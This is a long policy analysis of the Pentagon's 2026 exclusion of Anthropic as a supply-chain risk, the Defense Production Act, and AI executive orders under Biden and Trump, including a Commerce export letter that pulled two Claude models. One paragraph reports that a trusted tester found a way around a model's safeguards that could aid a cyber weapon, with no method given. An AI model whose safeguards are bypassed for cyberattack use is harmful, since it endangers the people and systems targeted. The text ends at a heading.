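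The administration never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which complicates the argument. Exclusion mainly threatens suppliers that the government can replace, while the Act is more useful against those that the government cannot replace, because it can compel them to keep delivering. Farrell's worry about Elon Musk and Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, is mostly about compulsion, but the court ruling that a successor would inherit is about exclusion.

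### What SpaceX and Palantir have at stake

Farrell illustrates the government's weakness with a phone call about the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the Pentagon feared that Musk would cut it off. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, wanted a contract so that Musk could not "wake up one morning and just decide" to stop. The Pentagon's acquisitions staff would normally negotiate such a contract, but Kahl called Musk himself from Paris, thanked him for his efforts, acknowledged what they had cost him and asked for a few weeks to arrange one. "If you cut this off, it doesn't end the war," Kahl recalled saying. The Pentagon confirmed a Starlink contract in June 2023. Farrell wonders how the call would have gone if an earlier administration had recently forced another technology company to supply what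 the government wanted.

Trump's public quarrel with Musk in 2025 showed how hard SpaceX is to replace. On 5 June, as they argued over a tax and spending bill, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's federal contracts after the quarrel and concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work.

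Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump the year before, so the quarrel supports Kalyanpur's warning about depending on a president's favour. The quarrel also led Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to urge Trump to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, almost nine months before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the same law.

Palantir is more exposed to an ordinary loss of business. In summer 2025 the Army signed an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which put 75 contracts under one set of terms. The $10 billion is a ceiling, so a later Army secretary could order less without finding that Palantir posed any risk. An order against another company can also hurt Palantir. It had built Anthropic's Claude into systems it supplied to the Pentagon, and once Anthropic was excluded, Palantir could no longer use it as a subcontractor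 on that work.

### Who predicts reuse and who objects only to the exclusion

Many people condemned Anthropic's exclusion, but few predicted that a later administration would use the same power against another company. Kat Duffy predicted this most plainly in her analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. She named Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Amazon and Google among the companies that had said almost nothing in public, and called their silence "acquiescence to a precedent that will eventually be used against them". Lockheed had gone further and promised to follow the president's direction and find other AI suppliers.

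In a New York Times interview, *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein imagined a Democratic president taking office in 2029 and finding that the government had contracts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Musk wants its model to be less "woke" than its rivals. If the Pentagon could distrust Claude because of the values Anthropic trains into it, Klein said, it "would not be crazy at all" for the new administration to call xAI a supply chain risk.

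Klein's guest was Dean Ball, who was the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan while working in the White House. Ball agreed that the problem was real. He said that a government may remove a model from its own systems, and from its contractors' work for it, because it distrusts the model's values, but he objected to the Pentagon's attempt to destroy the company. By Ball's standard, a Democratic administration could properly bar xAI from military systems as long as it left xAI free to sell to everyone else.

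Ball's prediction in *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional, is broader than Farrell's. "This threat will now hover over anyone who does business with the government," he wrote, including companies that use software the government might later exclude. He blames both parties for a long decline in which each administration governs more arbitrarily than the last. He therefore expects more abuse of power in general, rather than specifically a Democratic counter-attack on Trump's allies.

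Former defence and intelligence officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, came close to predicting that the power would be used again. In a letter to members of Congress, quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, they warned that the exclusion "sets a dangerous precedent" and would have consequences "far beyond this dispute". They did not say who might follow the precedent or against whom. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, criticised only the decision itself, calling it "massive overreach" that would hurt American AI companies and make it harder for the military to buy the best technology.

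The friend-of-the-court briefs, in which outsiders advise the judges, also deal mainly with the present case. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, accused the government of a "retaliatory vendetta" that threatened the market economy, though it granted that the government may decline to contract with companies that cannot meet its terms. It also argued that the section 3252 designation lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance that the Constitution requires Congress to give when it hands power to the executive. A court that accepted this argument would limit every later administration too.

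The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball is a fellow, wrote in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon's authority over supply chains "deserves serious respect", but that Congress had attached procedures and conditions to it. Norton Law filed a brief for the Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of "values-led investors", who argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers. None of these arguments depends on a prediction about 2029.

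The September ruling made warnings about other companies more common, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning did not depend on anything peculiar to Anthropic. Matt Schruers, the president of the trade association CCIA, said the decision "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Both have an interest in making the ruling sound as broad as possible, so their statements are not the best guide to how much a successor could do with it.

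### A hypothetical exclusion in 2029

In a hypothetical case, a Democratic defence secretary asks every supplier of satellite communications in March 2029 to give up any right to limit where US forces and their partners use its service. All agree except SpaceX, which wants a say before anyone uses Starlink to guide attack drones in a new conflict. Such limits are common, and Ball cites Starlink as an example of military technology with restrictions on the countries where it may be used. The secretary decides to exclude Starlink from defence contracts under section 4713, the power the Pentagon used against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case.

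The secretary could easily find that SpaceX poses a supply chain risk. FASCSA covers telecommunications services as well as software. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, SpaceX would "deny" a military use by refusing to allow it, and "manipulate" the service by controlling where Starlink terminals work. SpaceX's reasons would not matter, even if it sincerely wanted to prevent a wider war.

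The government would also have stronger facts than it had against Anthropic. It had to drop its claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude in the middle of an operation, but SpaceX runs the Starlink network and can cut off coverage whenever it chooses. The secretary could cite Kahl's 2022 call as evidence that the Pentagon had worried about this for years under a different president.

The secretary would have more trouble showing that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Ball suggested milder steps in Anthropic's case, such as telling contractors not to accept operational limits from their subcontractors or adding a clause against such limits to the procurement rules for classified AI. SpaceX could propose similar steps for satellite services. It could also point to the 2025 review of its contracts and argue that losing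 Starlink would endanger troops more than the company's terms do.

A careful secretary could answer with a narrow order, perhaps one that covers battlefield communications, leaves rocket launches alone and allows two years for the change. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though the Pentagon had kept using Claude in a war after declaring it a risk. Judges who followed that ruling would probably accept a more cautious order, although they would have less reason to defer in peacetime.

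Peace would also make it harder for the secretary to claim an emergency and skip advance notice, but the secretary would not need to skip it. Duffy puts the notice period at 30 days, a short delay for an administration starting a four-year term. SpaceX would receive the reasons and reply, and the secretary could consider the reply and exclude Starlink anyway. Following these steps would remove most of the due process claim that Anthropic made.

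SpaceX's best argument would be that the contract term was an excuse to punish Musk for his politics. The *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed by the free-speech group FIRE and allies including Cato, sets out a principle that would help him. The Pentagon generally has leeway to choose its suppliers, but under this principle a decision that would be lawful if made for other reasons is unlawful if the Pentagon would not have made it without a wish to retaliate for speech. As evidence of retaliation, Musk could look for insults from the new president, private messages between officials, or rival suppliers that kept similar restrictions and still did business with the Pentagon.

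Musk would probably lose in this example, because the secretary asked every supplier for the same term and only SpaceX refused. The majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim on similar grounds, and Schruers complained that the court had dismissed the government's public denunciations of Anthropic. Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic in California took a view of the government's motive that would be more helpful to Musk, but SpaceX could not challenge a section 4713 exclusion in her court. Musk would have a better case if the Pentagon had written the term with only SpaceX in mind.

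An exclusion confined to defence work would hurt SpaceX without destroying it. Defence contractors could still use Starlink for their other business, as they can with Claude. In the California case, the Justice Department accepted that the section 3252 designation also let them use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. SpaceX would keep its household subscribers, and it would keep its NASA contracts unless the president told other agencies to drop the company too. Lin's ruling would matter more in that case, because she treated the breadth of the campaign against Anthropic as evidence of retaliation.

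### Reasons a successor might hold back

Some of the losses Trump's allies might suffer under a Democratic president would come from ordinary purchasing decisions. Ball, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and Joel Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, all accept that the government and a supplier may stop doing business if they disagree over terms. If a new administration bought fewer Palantir licences because it preferred another product, Palantir would lose little beyond those sales. Farrell's argument is strongest where the government goes beyond its own purchases, for example by telling contractors whom they may hire or by compelling a company to supply it.

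SpaceX's importance to the government would protect it, though perhaps less than the 2025 review implies. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Claude was the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks. "The DOD has no backups," Ball said, in remarks that FAI (2026) collected. Yet the department had moved most of that work elsewhere by September. Rockets take much longer to replace than language models because they need years of development and test flights. SpaceX's launch business therefore looks safer than Starlink, and Starlink looks safer than xAI, whose model has several close substitutes. But where the government has no alternative, a hostile president would have more reason to try the Defense Production Act.

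Companies that accept "any lawful use" also give a successor weaker grounds for excluding them, since the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's refusal of that term. But the majority also relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and a company can sign the Pentagon's terms while its model still declines some requests or slants its answers. On that reasoning, a Democratic secretary could exclude xAI for its model's behavior, whatever its contract allowed.

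A new secretary could also change the terms, for example by requiring Palantir to build limits on domestic surveillance into its software. If Palantir refused, the majority's reading would fit less well, because a company that declines to add a restriction is not denying the Pentagon any use of its product. The secretary would need to rely on another part of the statute, perhaps the risk that a supplier will "extract data". The ruling is therefore more useful to an administration that wants fewer limits on military technology than to one that wants more, as a Democratic administration might.

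Democrats' public statements suggest that many of them would prefer restraint. In early March 2026 they told NOTUS that the dispute was a chance to present themselves as more reliable partners for the industry. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia accused Trump and Hegseth of attacking the right to private property. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called the exclusion "anti-business" and said he was working on a response through the annual defence bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, promised an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against technology companies over contract disputes. On 5 March Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York called the label "a dangerous misuse of a tool meant to address adversary-controlled technology".

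These politicians were defending a company that Trump had attacked, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would treat a company run by one of his friends. Democrats have been tougher on such companies. In November 2024 Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Jack Reed asked the attorney general and the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Musk's reported contacts with Russian officials, which they said raised serious questions about his reliability as a government contractor. In June 2025 Senator Ron Wyden, Ocasio-Cortez and other Democrats wrote to Karp demanding details of Palantir's work with Americans' tax records. Both letters raised concerns that a government might reasonably have about any contractor, but a finding that Musk was unreliable would be a natural first step towards an exclusion.

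Republicans in Congress would not be in a strong position to object. Most of those who spoke to reporters when Hegseth excluded Anthropic avoided criticising him, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. Senator Mike Rounds said he had not yet had a full briefing. Representative Brian Mast went a little further, saying he wanted all the American AI companies "in our toolbox". Some of the Pentagon's outside supporters have also made arguments that a Democratic defence secretary could use against SpaceX. Leigh Ann O'Neill of the America First Policy Institute, for example, complained that Anthropic wanted to be treated as the future of American power until "American power asks something of it".

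The political incentives therefore conflict, and a future president's choice may depend on whether the party's voters care more about punishing Musk or about restoring normal rules. Administrations have redirected inherited powers before, including the power to pressure banks over which customers they serve.

A president who wanted to retaliate would not need Hegseth's example. Trump threatened Musk's contracts before anyone had excluded an American AI company, and Bannon thought of seizing SpaceX without a precedent. But officials who carry out such orders worry about losing in court, and before September 2026 a lawyer would have had to warn a defence secretary that section 4713 might cover only hostile acts. The D.C. Circuit has removed that doubt for now. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's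 own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. If the full court agrees with him, a later president could still threaten SpaceX's contracts, but the exclusion of Starlink in the hypothetical case would fail at the first finding.

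## AI executive orders and the Defense Production Act from Biden to Trump

No new president has yet inherited the exclusion of Anthropic, so we can only guess what a successor would do with it. The Defense Production Act is firmer evidence, because administrations of both parties have turned to it to deal with AI companies. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. Thirteen months later, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

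### Biden's reporting duty

Most of the tasks in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, bound only federal agencies. The main exception was section 4.2 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons.

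A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

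Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs use much less than the theoretical maximum, so a month would be more realistic. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

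The order did not require anyone to obtain approval. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden used the Defense Production Act to require these reports. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government must generally keep the companies' answers confidential.

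Another part of section 4.2, which had a different legal basis, called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. In his message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden tied these rules to an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The rules built on a plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, which Trump had ordered on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

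### The Republican objections

Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order. The 2024 Republican platform called it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The ideological complaint fits the order's passages on discrimination and equity much better than its reporting requirement.

Republicans also objected on legal grounds. In March 2024 a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Congress had passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that factories would fill military orders first. Critics thought Biden was using it to regulate a civilian industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate. The Mercatus Center observed that much of the order concerned harms such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs,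 which have little to do with defence.

Biden's supporters could answer that the reporting duty dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and theft by foreign powers. Congress has also broadened the Act's definition of national defence over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains, and it now extends to critical infrastructure. This answer is a good defence of an occasional survey of the industry, but a weaker one of a permanent duty to report safety tests, which looks more like supervision than study. No company sued over the duty before Trump revoked the order, so no court settled the question.

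### What the change of president undid

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Revocation ended the instructions to agencies but did not cancel what they had already done. In a second order on 23 January, Trump told officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

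The reporting duty disappeared most easily because Commerce had never finished the rule for it. The department collected some information through surveys in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule on 11 September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold, whether already under way or planned to begin within six months. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report at first. The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

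A finished rule would have taken Commerce longer to repeal. But the new Republican Congress could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act, and that would also have stopped later administrations from bringing it back. Biden's Commerce Department never finished the rule, so a future president can still try again.

The White House budget office issued two memos under Biden, one in March 2024 on how agencies use AI and one that autumn on how they buy it. Trump's budget office replaced both on 3 April 2025. The new memos dropped the requirements to look for discriminatory effects and to let people opt out of some automated decisions. They kept the chief AI officer in each agency, the public inventories of AI uses, and minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses, including testing before deployment and human oversight.

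Biden's most ambitious export rule lasted four months and never took full effect. On 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, the Commerce Department announced a framework for "AI diffusion" that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries, including India and Poland, faced limits on how many chips they could import.

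The rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the reporting duty. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Nvidia, which had campaigned against the rule, gained from its withdrawal, but so did every other American chip seller.

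Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre still tests American models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, but it now also examines Chinese models and opposes foreign rules that burden American companies.

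### Why some of it survived

Some of these measures rested on laws that Trump could not revoke. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the Office of Management and Budget to give agencies guidance on AI, and a December 2022 law requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI. Trump had signed the 2020 act, and his December 2020 order had started the inventories, so he had political as well as legal reasons to keep both. His 2021 order on cloud companies also remained in force after he revoked Biden's additions to it.

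Testing of new models continued under Trump because the companies had agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 that gave NIST access to their major models before and after release. These agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, and they dealt with threats such as cyberattacks, which worried officials in both parties. By contrast, Trump's officials removed almost everything in Biden's programme that concerned discrimination.

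Biden's plan to build data centres on federal land followed a similar course. He ordered it in January 2025, a few days before leaving office, and Trump left the order in place until July, when he replaced it with his own. In the new order, Trump dropped Biden's climate and diversity conditions and told agencies to speed up permits, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI Focused Executive Orders*. Agencies still offer federal sites to data-centre developers. This is a mild form of reuse, because Trump kept the power and changed the conditions attached to it.

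### Trump's conditions for suppliers and states

One of the orders Trump signed on 23 July 2025 was on "woke AI". It lets agencies buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, neutrality means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). HSToday reported that contracts must include clauses that could make suppliers pay for violations. Under the order, a supplier that fails to correct a violation may have to pay for removing its model.

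The government may decide what software it buys, and it is reasonable for an agency to want neutral answers. The order also applies to every supplier. But it names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma, and no accepted test can show whether a model is neutral, so an official could be strict with one company and lenient with another. A Democratic president could keep the neutrality clause and issue guidance that treats the model from Musk's xAI as biased.

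On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that different state laws create. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it created a team in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

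A successor could revoke this order and drop any unfinished lawsuits, but a final judgment against a state law would be much harder to undo and could outlast the order. A Democratic president could use the same method against AI laws in Texas or Florida. However, a court might find that Congress never allowed the executive to attach such conditions to the broadband money.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many civilian agencies, published draft terms that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, much as Hegseth had required of military suppliers in January. The draft came days after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which suggests that officials wanted to prevent a similar dispute at a civilian agency. It also included the July order's neutrality requirement. The two requirements are in some tension,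 because a supplier would have to give up its own limits on use while accepting the government's limits on its model's output.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump had repealed Biden's reporting duty, but by 2026 his own administration wanted to see powerful models before their release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the reason was the models' growing ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic's Mythos model had made plain. In May Trump cancelled the release of one version of an order on the subject, which Defense One (2026) attributed to industry complaints of overregulation. On 2 June he signed a narrower order. It asked companies for access 30 days before public release, while an earlier outline had asked for 90, according to the same Defense One report.

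Under section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides based on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities, after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

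Trump's request to AI companies is voluntary, while Biden's was compulsory, but in some ways it goes further, because officials can test models themselves instead of relying on companies' test results. Biden also used a published numerical threshold that any company could check. Trump's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two similar models alike. The secrecy does have a purpose, since foreign hackers could learn from a published test what the government fears. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers who decline to take part could leave gaps, and that Trump's order continues a shift from Biden's broad view of AI safety towards security against attack.

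The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than the ban on licensing AI products that Defense One reported. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### An export order for two Claude models

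On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and an editor at Lawfare, considers this the first time the government has enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

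Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rule. Biden's officials had sent such a letter to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop sales of its best chips to China. Trump's officials applied the same tool to the use of a model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Trump administration's letter cited the section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets Commerce notify a company that particular exports require a licence.

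According to the government's account, as given by Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. If that account is right, the government had a strong case for acting quickly, because waiting for comments on a draft rule could have allowed a cyberattack that could not be undone.

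Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Hegseth celebrated the letter as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His comment and the singling out of one developer suggest retaliation, but the government was acting on a specific warning from a trusted tester, which is a better reason than the Pentagon had for calling Anthropic a saboteur.

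The letter's legal weakness is its breadth. Sending a model's weights abroad is clearly an export, but Rozenshtein doubts that a foreigner receives an export by typing a question into a model on an American server. He notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 because export law had not traditionally covered such remote use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter's use of export law unprecedented.

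Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public. No court ruled on the letter, so a later president could use the same method without a judgment on it. This may be the easiest of the powers described here to reuse against a company out of favour. It requires only one letter, it can stop a product overnight, and courts have little power to review it.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant in the June order, since a developer deciding whether to offer early access now knew that Commerce could restrict its model anyway. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and announced another voluntary safety pact. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amodei and Musk attended. The order Trump signed that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super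 Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), though a successor could easily undo that change.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act originally had seven titles. In 1953 Congress renewed only three and let the others expire, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act therefore no longer supports the seizure of SpaceX that Steve Bannon urged in 2025. Of the remaining titles, Title III funds production through loans, grants and purchases, and Title VII includes the power Biden used to demand information.

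Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. A factory that receives such an order for steel plate must deliver it before serving customers who ordered earlier. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these priority orders a year, most of them routine.

The rules for these orders contain exceptions that would have mattered to Anthropic. A supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. But it must not give the government worse terms than it gives comparable customers.

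Lawfare's analysis of Hegseth's threat found that its legality depended on what he demanded. The simplest demand would have been for the existing Claude without the contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described the threat in roughly this way, as a plan to use the software even if the company did not agree. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were established terms, since it imposed stricter ones on everyone else. The government could have replied that the exception for established terms concerns commercial terms such as price, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Neither argument is obviously stronger.

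A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain military tasks would have been much harder to defend. Anthropic had never sold a version of Claude without those refusals, so the government would have been ordering a new product. The company could also have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what Claude says. Experts told the Associated Press that using the Defense Production Act this way would be unprecedented and could lead to lawsuits (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

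Hegseth still had an understandable reason to consider the Act, since the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude on its classified networks and Congress wrote Title I for suppliers whose goods the military cannot do without. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, saw a contradiction between needing Claude and calling it a security risk, as Judge Lin later did. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because depending on a supplier is most dangerous when the buyer does not trust it. But they lead to opposite remedies, compelling the supplier to sell or excluding it, and within days the administration chose exclusion.

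### One law, two powers

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Hegseth's threat, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the Act | Demand for information (Title VII, section 705) | Most plausibly, priority orders and allocation (Title I) |
| Companies affected | Every developer above a published threshold | Anthropic |
| What they would have to do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Supply Claude without its restrictions |
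| Control over the product | None | New terms of use, and possibly retraining |
| How it ended | Trump revoked the order before Commerce finished its rule | The administration dropped the threat within three days |

Hegseth's threat relied on a different part of the Defense Production Act from the one Biden had used to demand information, so strictly speaking it did not reuse Biden's power. The part Hegseth relied on has its own conditions, and the Pentagon had used it for decades before anyone regulated AI. He could have made the same threat even if Biden had never signed his order.

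The two cases also differ in how much room they left for favouritism. Biden's threshold applied to companies regardless of their politics, and they faced no penalty for reporting bad news. Hegseth threatened a single company during a dispute. Critics who say Biden helped make Hegseth's threat possible therefore overstate the legal connection.

Biden applied the Defense Production Act, a defence mobilisation law, to the most powerful AI models in peacetime and without a vote in Congress. That made it harder for Democrats to argue in 2026 that the Act had no place in AI policy. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim argued instead that Hegseth was abusing it. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give him and Trump "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Kim warned that he would "shatter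 the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong Act.

That consensus has allowed each administration to widen the Act's uses. The first Trump administration and Biden's invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Biden later used it for clean energy, and Trump has since used it for minerals and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Energy is the clearest case of reuse, because each president used the Act to support energy industries that his own party favoured. In AI, Trump revoked Biden's order but left in place the section of the Act it relied on, so his Commerce Department, or the next president's, could demand the same reports at any time.

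Such a demand would have to come soon, because most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for only a few months at a time. The annual defence bill of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it again, to 11 December, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the programmes the stopgap funding bill extended.

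The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The margins are weak evidence of support for the Act itself, since members were voting to keep the whole government open. A separate House bill would renew the Act for five years. If Congress lets the date pass, the president will lose the power to demand information and compel supply until Congress acts. A few sections never expire, including the one that lets the government review foreign investments in American companies.

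## Amazon and Xiaomi: two Pentagon disputes that passed from Trump to Biden

Two disputes from Trump's first term help show what a change of president does for a company that the government has singled out. They are a better guide than Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, which helped every large developer equally. Amazon said it lost a $10 billion Pentagon contract because Trump disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, on a list of companies tied to China's military six days before Biden took office. Biden's Pentagon had dropped both disputed decisions by July 2021, but only after judges ruled against the government.

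### The JEDI contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was a plan to put much of the Pentagon's data and software in a commercial cloud, meaning computers that a company runs in its own data centres and rents out. It would have served classified and unclassified networks, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018. It planned to choose one supplier and spend up to $10 billion over ten years, expecting a single contract to bring better prices and cost less to manage.

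Rivals suspected that the Pentagon had written the requirements to suit Amazon, then the largest cloud company. A company that objects to how an agency runs a competition can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress that recommends remedies, or with the Court of Federal Claims, which can halt a contract. Oracle and IBM filed protests with the Accountability Office in 2018 and failed. Oracle then went to the court, which ruled for the Pentagon in July 2019.

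Trump said publicly that complaints about the contract deserved investigation. A former aide to Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in a book that Trump had called Mattis in summer 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid. Trump also had a political grievance, because Bezos owned the Washington Post, whose coverage Trump often attacked. On 25 October 2019 the Pentagon gave the contract to Microsoft.

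Amazon protested in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids because of Trump's hostility to the company. According to The Washington Times (2021), the Pentagon vehemently denied that Trump had influenced the award. On 13 February 2020 the court ordered the Pentagon to stop work on the $10 billion JEDI contract because Amazon would probably prove that the Pentagon had made an error in evaluating one part of Microsoft's proposal. Amazon did not have to prove anything about Trump's motives to get the order.

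### What the inspector general could not learn

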